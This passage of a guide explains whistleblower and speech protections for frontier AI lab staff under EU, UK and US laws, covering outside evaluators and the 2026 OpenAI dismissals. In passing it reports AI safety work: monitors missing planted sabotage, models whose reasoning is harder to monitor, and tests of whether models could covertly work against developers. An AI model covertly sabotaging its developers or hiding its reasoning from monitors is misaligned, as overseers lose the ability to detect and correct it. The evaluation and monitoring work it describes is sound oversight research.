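An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but at serious risk. The Directive protects her only if EU law governs her working relationship. The immunity in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers confidential reports to federal, state and local officials, so it would not cover a report to an official in Brussels. She would be safer reporting to California's attorney general.

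The Directive sometimes protects people who go to the press or post online, which US whistleblower laws seldom do. For example, it protects someone who has reported to a public authority, either directly or after reporting to the company, and has seen no appropriate action by the deadline. Koivula and Koch suggest that an unanswered internal report is enough, but Article 15 also requires a report to an authority in this case.

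A person can go public straight away if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would probably bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because officials are colluding with the company. The information must still concern a breach of EU law, and she may reveal trade secrets only as far as necessary to expose it. The engineer might qualify on the ground of imminent danger if his untested model were already on sale. The researcher probably would not, because her company has not built the model yet.

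### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many frontier AI researchers depend on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act protects employees, agency workers and many contractors from their first day. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a breach of a legal obligation or a likely danger to anyone's health or safety.

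The legal obligation can arise under foreign law, so an engineer in London could report that his company broke SB 53 by skipping a test, even though no British statute requires the test. The researcher could rely on the danger itself. An appeal tribunal has read "likely" in this Act to mean more probable than not. To warn about a small chance of catastrophe, she therefore needs to believe only that people will probably be *in danger*, which is easier to defend than a prediction that they will probably be hurt.

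The rules for protection are least strict when a worker tells her employer, and become stricter as she discloses the information more widely. To be protected when she reports to a regulator on the official list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the regulator is responsible for the matter. Britain has no single regulator for AI, so someone with evidence about loss of control of an AI system may struggle to find the right one.

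If she tells a journalist, the law protects her only if she is also not acting for personal gain and the disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances. Unless the matter is exceptionally serious, she must also have already told her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. If her employer dismisses her for a protected disclosure, there is no upper limit on compensation. Of the laws discussed here, only this one clearly can protect a worker who tells the press about a danger that breaks no rule.

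### The two disclosures under each law

The table assumes that the company is a large frontier developer, that each person works where the law applies, and that each reports to an authority the law recognises.

| Law | Engineer: the company skipped a promised test | Researcher: a danger that breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only if he counts as safety staff | Possibly, if she can show a specific danger from a catastrophic risk |
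| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Probably, from January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| New York RAISE Act | No whistleblower protection | No whistleblower protection |
| Illinois frontier law | From 2028, if he counts as safety staff | Possibly, from January 2027, on California's test |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | From 2028, or now if he believes the untested model is a substantial and specific danger | Yes, if she believes in good faith that the danger is substantial and specific |
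| Connecticut's frontier rules | Uncertain, and probably only if the untested model poses a catastrophic risk | Possibly, on a test much like California's |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if a publicly traded company misled its investors about testing | Only if such a company misled its investors about the danger |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if the company misled investors and he has reported to the SEC | Only if the company misled investors and she has reported to the SEC |
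| EU Directive and AI Act | Yes, if leaving out the test breached the AI Act | Only if her results also point to a breach of the AI Act |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Probably, since breaches of foreign law count | Yes, if she reasonably believes people are likely to be in danger |

In California the researcher has the weaker protection of the two, although her warning may concern a much greater danger. Before reporting, she should ask a lawyer to help her look for a broken promise or a misleading statement connected with it. The engineer's report to the attorney general can be very short:

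> The company released this model on June 3. In its published safety framework, the company says it will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. It did not run that test on this model. I believe this violates section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, which requires the company to comply with its framework. The release team's records for May will show which tests the company ran.

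With this, an investigator knows what to ask the company for, and the engineer has not copied a document or revealed how the test works.

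## Sharing information with outside evaluators and safety groups

The researcher whose monitors did badly on a prototype could also take her results to an outside evaluator. METR, a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, has staff who could repeat her tests, which an attorney general's office probably could not do. But SB 53 does not protect disclosures to evaluators. Unless another law protects her, she can tell them only what the company allows, and it is often unclear what that is.

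### Why safety staff talk to outsiders

Evaluators rarely know a company well enough to know what to ask for. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. An employee who remembers which training run behaved oddly can save them days of searching. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

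Employees have their own reasons to talk to outside evaluators and safety groups. An outside evaluator has no release date to meet, so colleagues may trust its findings more than another team's. Some safety problems also involve several companies. If one company gains an advantage by making its models harder to monitor, competitors will be tempted to do the same, and its staff cannot work out a common limit without talking to people outside the company.

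Permission becomes unclear because a company usually approves a project, not everything its staff say while working on it. An engineer with permission to discuss an incident with METR may not know whether she can mention a planned model that would make such incidents harder to detect. She may think a document is safe to share once she has removed the technical details, while the security department considers the idea itself secret. An outsider investigating an incident under contract may also be campaigning for an industry-wide rule, and the company may have approved conversations only about the incident.

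### The dismissals of October 2026

All of these problems arose at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Around October 1, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Before joining OpenAI, they and co-authors from several companies had started a paper on monitoring models through their written reasoning, or chain of thought.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published a week after the dismissals. Korbak had studied why OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class, were harder to monitor than earlier ones. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the Pacing the Frontier petition later popularised. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment,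 meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine the incident and made Korbak the technical contact. The scope of METR's work caused friction inside the company, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

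METR assigned two of its staff to the investigation and contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents did. They could describe the general terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their report. They concluded that OpenAI had removed nothing important without their noting it, and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

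Greenblatt was also campaigning on the subject that worried Balesni, and that summer he drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason for longer without writing down the steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

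On September 1, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation into the leak. The security team called in several employees, including the three, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

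A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Korbak wrote on X that the company put nothing in writing, KJZZ reported. It told him only that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had said or when. He also said that talking to METR was his job (Associated Press, 2026). Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property.

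Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove that access nearly a year earlier, but it wasn't removed, and that her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

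The three addressed their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that the Hugging Face inquiry was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They denied being the source for The Information and said the article had damaged their own work on limits that several companies could accept. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but OpenAI had never raised the rumour with them. They asked the company to go ahead with outside auditors, keep its models monitorable and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

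OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but they declined to argue about individual cases in public. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the letter that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

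On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

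### Comparing the two accounts

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff use Signal to talk to Greenblatt? | Yes, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Yes, and the company had not approved Signal | Agreed |
| Did the three share confidential information outside? | No | They mishandled sensitive information | Disputed, and OpenAI has not published what the information was |
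| Were the rules clear? | No, the company was still writing some of them | Yes | Disputed, and OpenAI has not said publicly which rules it applied |
| What did Wang do wrong? | She opened one email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem | OpenAI has not published what the problem was |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Because of their safety work or their contact with outsiders | They broke policies more than once, and not only in work with an evaluator | Disputed |
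| Who was the source for The Information? | None of them | It named nobody in its October 9 statement | Unknown |

OpenAI's position is strongest on the choice of channel. Its policy treats using unapproved channels as misconduct, and a company looking for a leak has reason to worry about messages it cannot recover. Disappearing messages protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, but they also delete evidence that could clear the sender. But OpenAI says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and it has not explained the others.

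A company may have good reason not to publish an employee's misconduct, but that does not explain why it would withhold the details from the employee. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers directly. If the policies were clear, OpenAI could also quote the relevant sentences without revealing anything private. Still, it may have evidence that would change most people's minds. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company's explanation fits anything from a pretext to a breach that it had to punish. Courts have a test for distinguishing a pretext from a real breach, but no court has ruled on this case.

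The dismissals can discourage other staff even if they were justified. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because people who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which of their own conversations are safe.

### What Anthropic lets METR see and publish

Until autumn 2026, companies usually kept more control over outside evaluations. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had tested the model in June under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR had more freedom in a study of several companies earlier that year. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participants could redact non-public information about themselves or withdraw, but METR notified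 them by sending the draft a week before publication, without asking for their approval.

From July 21 to August 11, OpenAI also ran a pilot in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that their company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

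Anthropic announced much better terms on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. They may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

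Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

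Excluding architecture leaves a serious gap, because OpenAI's search for a leaker concerned this kind of information. METR can test whether a finished model's written reasoning is informative, but Anthropic's staff may be unable to tell METR about a planned design that would hide the reasoning. Anthropic may have spent a great deal on the model by the time METR can measure the problem.

Anthropic made the exclusion because it considers details of architecture especially likely to leak. That concern is reasonable, since an evaluator's employee might later join a competitor, or someone might break into the evaluator's computers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

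### OpenAI's November agreements

On September 12 Altman had promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Koch and two co-authors (2026) note in their commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI also signed a White House accord two days before the dismissals. Companies that signed it committed to working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

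On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi quote the company's description of what each will do.

- Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring still needs an agreement on scope.
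- Transluce will spend about six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two also plan an eight-week follow-up in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

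Apollo's published terms are the most informative about employees. OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors may interview, and it can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, so the employee should assume that OpenAI will find out.

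OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two days during training, Apollo can publish this only after finding the gap in the logs or getting OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

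Attestation is useful because employees can be wrong or resentful, and the company has to stand behind a statement it attests to. But OpenAI also learns from the request what someone said. If Apollo has interviewed 12 people and only two of them worked on that monitor, the company can easily guess who talked. A better rule would let Apollo publish a statement, labelled as unconfirmed, when two employees give it separately, and would forbid OpenAI to look for the source.

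### The former researchers' objections

Korbak, Wang and Balesni see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Balesni says that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

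Von Arx similarly complains that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Without Slack, an evaluator sees the documents OpenAI provides but misses the arguments staff had over them. Thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but also welcomes the agreements as a voluntary first step with credible partners.

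Assessors at OpenAI do not have employee-like access, because they must ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, while an employee needs no special permission to ask a colleague a question. They do have a way to get statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. These are fair points for a pilot, and the agreements will probably produce useful findings about particular models.

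### What a clear rule for staff would include

Korbak and his colleagues asked for rules so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A company could settle most of the questions in their case on one page. For a company with an evaluator on site, it might read:

> You may discuss any safety matter with the METR staff on the attached list, as you would with a colleague on the alignment team. This covers only their work for METR. Do not share customer data, legally privileged material or details that would help someone copy a model's architecture. You may always tell them that a current or planned design makes a model harder to monitor, and by how much. Use company Slack or the Signal group that Security has approved, and do not turn on disappearing messages. If you are unsure, ask the evaluation liaison, who will answer in writing within two working days. You may rely on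 that answer even if we later change the rule. If you share something by mistake in good faith and report it within a day, we will not dismiss you for it. Before we discipline anyone under this rule, we will tell them in writing what they shared, with whom and which sentence they broke, and someone outside their reporting line will hear their answer. We will not ask METR who told it something. Nothing here limits your right to report to a government body or talk to a lawyer.

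A company will find the sentence about planned designs the hardest to accept, because competitors could learn something just from knowing that it plans such a model, even without technical details. The company could reduce this risk by requiring METR to keep the plan confidential while letting it publish its conclusion that monitoring is likely to get worse. Without some such permission, evaluators will know the least about the designs most important to their work.

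Under this rule, Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal, and Balesni could have pointed to a written answer about his proposal. The rule would not have revealed who spoke to The Information, and OpenAI could still have dismissed anyone who did. It would also have helped Wang little, because his case was about an executive's inbox, but the same promises of written reasons and leniency for mistakes would make sense in a company's general policy on confidential information.

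An employee whose company has no such rule can ask for permission one conversation at a time. Before meeting METR, the researcher with the failing monitors could write to her manager and the legal team:

> On Thursday I plan to tell METR that our monitors missed four in ten planted acts of sabotage on the prototype. I will not describe the design or share files, and I will use company Slack. Please confirm in writing by Wednesday that this is allowed.

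She should not treat silence as permission. If the company refuses, she has a dated record that it kept a safety result from its own evaluator, which she can include in a report to the attorney general.

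## Criticising the company in public while employed

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had also spoken publicly about the company under their own names. According to thezvi, Tomek Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for speaking out. If it had dismissed Korbak for that post, he would probably have had no legal remedy, even though he revealed no secret.

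### Opinions, public facts and secrets

A confidentiality agreement does not normally cover opinions, or facts the company has already published. But an insider's opinion can reveal confidential information. A researcher who builds monitors is taking a position in a public debate when she posts that nobody should build a model that people cannot monitor, but if she adds "after what I saw this week", she also tells readers that her company has a bad result. Confirming a leak can also be a breach. An employee who replied that The Information's article about Astra was accurate would have told competitors something they could not be sure of before.

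It helps if the employee links a public source for every fact and makes clear that she speaks only for herself. Before an interview, she should decide which subjects she will not discuss, and then decline every question about them. If she denies one false rumour, reporters will draw conclusions when she refuses to comment on the next.

Keeping secrets out of a post protects her from a lawsuit over confidentiality, but not from dismissal. The table covers the case where she works in California, is not a supervisor and has not signed a non-disparagement clause.

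| What she posts | Does it reveal a secret? | Her best protection against dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| "We release models faster than anyone can test them." | Not if she relies on published documents | Probably none |
| "My team wants more testers, because we all work weekends before a release." | Probably not | Federal labour law and California's law on working conditions |
| "The governor should sign the audit bill, whatever my employer thinks." | No | California's law on political activity |
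| "Our monitors missed four in ten planted acts of sabotage." | Yes | Almost certainly none, although EU and British law protect some public disclosures |

### Acting together over working conditions

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". This right can cover two colleagues who publish a joint complaint, or one employee who speaks for a group, but it does not cover a purely personal complaint.

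The complaint must also concern their interests as employees. In 2026 over 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that collects data on how they use their computers, including keystrokes, to train AI models (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*). Their petition was plainly about working conditions. A warning about danger to other people usually does not meet this requirement. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board held that the Act did not protect the call, because the nurses were acting for the residents' welfare and not over their own working conditions. AI researchers who warn the public about a model are in much the same position as the nurses.

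Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that many safety demands are also workplace demands, such as better staffing of safety teams and protection for whistleblowers. AI that automates AI research would also automate the researchers' own jobs. The argument is reasonable, and the Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that employees can appeal to lawmakers over their interests as employees. It is strongest when employees who write a public letter explain in it how their demands relate to their jobs, because a researcher who writes only about human extinction will find it hard to argue later that she was concerned about working conditions.

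The Act excludes supervisors. A supervisor is someone who has authority to hire, dismiss, discipline or assign work to others, or has certain other powers, and who uses independent judgment and acts for the employer. One such power is enough, so a senior researcher who decides which engineer works on which project may be a supervisor even if her title is "member of technical staff". The Board also excludes managers who set company policy. The Act therefore often does not protect the people whose warnings the public would take most seriously.

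An employee who believes the company has punished her for concerted activity must file a charge with the Board within six months. She cannot sue under the Act herself, so her case depends on whether the Board's lawyers take it up. If she wins, the Board can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. The Board has become less independent of the president. The Supreme Court recently declined to hear former Board member Gwynne Wilcox's appeal against a ruling that allowed her dismissal (Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*).

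### Disloyal criticism

Even employees who act together can lose their protection if they attack the company's product. The rule comes from a 1953 Supreme Court case about technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, owned by the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company. During a contract dispute, they handed out leaflets accusing the station of treating Charlotte as a second-class city by showing poor programmes. The leaflets did not mention the dispute. The Court held that the company could dismiss them for disloyalty.

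Under the test that grew out of this case, employees' public criticism stays protected if they make clear that it relates to a labour dispute and if it is not too disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minnesota who wanted paid sick leave put up posters showing two identical sandwiches, one supposedly made by a healthy worker and one by a sick worker, and asked whether customers could tell the difference. The link to their working conditions was obvious, but in 2017 a federal appeals court held that the franchise could dismiss the organisers, because they had attacked the safety of its food.

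Other courts have tolerated harsher criticism, but this case is a bad sign for AI staff because a statement like "We are too few to test this model properly, so it may be dangerous" has the same structure as the sandwich poster. A calm tone helps, and it matters more now that the Board's Republican majority has dropped tests that gave workers some leeway for outbursts (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*).

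### California's laws on politics and working conditions

California protects some speech that federal law does not. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. The state's Supreme Court held in 1979 that political activity includes promoting a cause as well as supporting a candidate. In 2003 a state appeals court let an editor pursue his claim that his newspaper had dismissed him for criticising a politician on the radio.

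These sections probably protect an engineer who campaigns for an AI bill that her company opposes. They may have protected Jasmine Wang, another of the dismissed OpenAI researchers, when she posted that she had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. It is much less clear that they protect someone who tells her own company to slow down, because the company can argue that she was criticising its business rather than taking part in politics.

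Section 232.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers to punish employees for disclosing information about their working conditions. Unlike the National Labor Relations Act, it covers supervisors and protects employees who speak alone. It does not let employees disclose trade secrets or other proprietary information. Courts have held that another part of the Code, which mentions lawful conduct outside working hours, creates no new rights, so it does not by itself protect an employee's weekend posts.

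Protection in other states varies widely. New York's law on off-duty political activity covers little beyond running for office, campaigning for candidates and raising funds. Connecticut goes furthest by letting private employees sue if their employer punishes them for speech that the First Amendment would protect from the government, as long as the speech does not substantially interfere with their work.

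A group of testers in California who wanted to use as many of these protections as possible might write:

> We are eleven engineers who test models before release. We worked every weekend before the last three releases, and two colleagues have left because of it. We ask the company to hire more testers and to let us delay a release when we have not finished. We also support the state's audit bill, because outside auditors would take some of this pressure off us. We speak for ourselves and not for the company.

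The testers would have a good claim if the company dismissed them for this letter. But they have left out their view that the models are unsafe, which is what they most want the public to know.

### The SpaceX letter

Eight engineers at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sent management an open letter in June 2022 about Musk's sexually explicit posts on Twitter. They called his behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment" and asked executives to distance the company from it and enforce its anti-harassment policy (International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*). The next day SpaceX dismissed four of them for writing and distributing the letter. The other four lost their jobs over the following weeks, after they admitted to investigators that they had helped with it (Santiago (2026), in *SpaceX loses bid to force fired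 workers’ harassment case into arbitration*).

The engineers seemed to have a strong case under section 7, since they had acted together over their work environment. The Board issued a complaint against SpaceX in 2024. SpaceX sued, arguing that the Board's structure was unconstitutional, and won a court order that paused the case. It also argued that it fell under the separate labour law for railways and airlines. In January 2026 the agency that oversees those industries agreed, saying that "space transport includes air travel" (The National Law Review's *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX, Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle* (2026)). The Board dismissed its complaint on February 9 without deciding whether the firings were legal.

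Workers covered by the railway and airline law have no equivalent right to act together over their working conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026). This could matter to AI researchers because xAI is now part of SpaceX, though nobody has yet decided whether xAI's staff also fall under that law.

The engineers had also sued under California law, and SpaceX tried to move the suit to private arbitration. On November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the suit could stay in court because of the federal exemption for sexual harassment disputes. The majority held that the exemption covers claims of retaliation for opposing harassment, and that workers need only assert that the conduct was harassment. The case now returns to the trial judge, and SpaceX can still contest every allegation.

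More than four years after the letter, no court or agency has decided whether SpaceX broke the law. Engineers who had written about the safety of an AI model would have had a weaker claim under section 7, and they could not have used the exemption for sexual harassment claims to avoid arbitration.

### A small letter with strong demands

Joint letters are useful even when the law does not protect them, because a company finds it harder to dismiss a hundred people than one. The thirteen people who signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024 did not have that advantage. All four current OpenAI employees among them stayed anonymous. The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, summarises:

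- make and enforce no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and with regulators;
- support a culture of open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets;
- do not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most radical, because it would let an employee publish confidential information about a risk if the company had ignored her. No frontier company appears to have accepted it. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems", according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). Two weeks earlier, it had promised to drop its non-disparagement clauses. California has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal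 channel for safety staff, which is part of the second principle.

Some readers found the accompanying allegations thin. The one specific complaint that the organiser Daniel Kokotajlo made in press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the signers may have had more to tell but that their agreements forbade it. That is plausible, but outsiders could not check it. Anyone who criticises a company without revealing secrets faces the same problem.

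### A large petition with a modest request

The Pacing the Frontier petition appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control AI systems, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the speed of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

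*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the signatory list as it stood that day, with 1,134 names, including 62 from Meta. The figures below come from a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). Trask took the number of employees from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
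| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

People kept signing, and the dismissed researchers later counted 394 signers from OpenAI. Wang put the total at 1,386, which she guessed was 8–10% of the staff of all frontier companies. Her percentage is higher than Trask's 4% partly because more people had signed by then, but mainly because she must have assumed a much smaller workforce.

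Employers were unusually supportive of the petition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). An employee who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with her employer, so the petition is little evidence of how companies treat dissent. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, nearly a quarter, did not give their names. Some may have disliked publicity or signed before they knew that executives supported the petition, but a company that wants open debate should find out why people withheld their names.

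The petition's wording was vague enough for people with very different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the petition was still "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed as much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

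Thezvi answers, probably rightly, that the organisers could not have said more without losing important signers. Employees who plan a joint letter face the same choice between saying more and keeping signers. A letter with a thousand signers can show that a worry is common, but it cannot easily show that a particular company made a particular mistake, because most signers will not have seen the evidence.

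### What each company tolerates

Outsiders learn about the companies' norms on posts and interviews mostly from executives' statements and from what staff do. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes "largely freewheeling policies" that let top researchers celebrate results, insult competitors and give their opinions on X.

OpenAI has made the broadest public promise. In a statement on October 9, quoted by Financial Express, it described its internal debates as "often spirited and highly critical" and said it had championed the voices of the three people it had just dismissed. Senior staff do speak frankly. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The norms for research papers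 seem stricter. Miles Brundage, who led a policy team, said when he left in 2024 that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Fortune, 2024).

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Several Anthropic employees publicly endorsed his criticisms. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% (The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026)).

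Google's practice is looser than its contracts. Andreas Kirsch wrote in September, while he still worked for Google DeepMind, that he was "worried that AI will kill us all", although his contract forbade him to criticise Google. Strictly speaking, he criticised a technology rather than the company, which may matter to Google. The new contracts that Google introduced that autumn still forbid employees to criticise the company while they work there.

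There is less evidence about Meta and xAI. Several senior Meta scientists signed the petition, but thezvi found xAI conspicuously missing.

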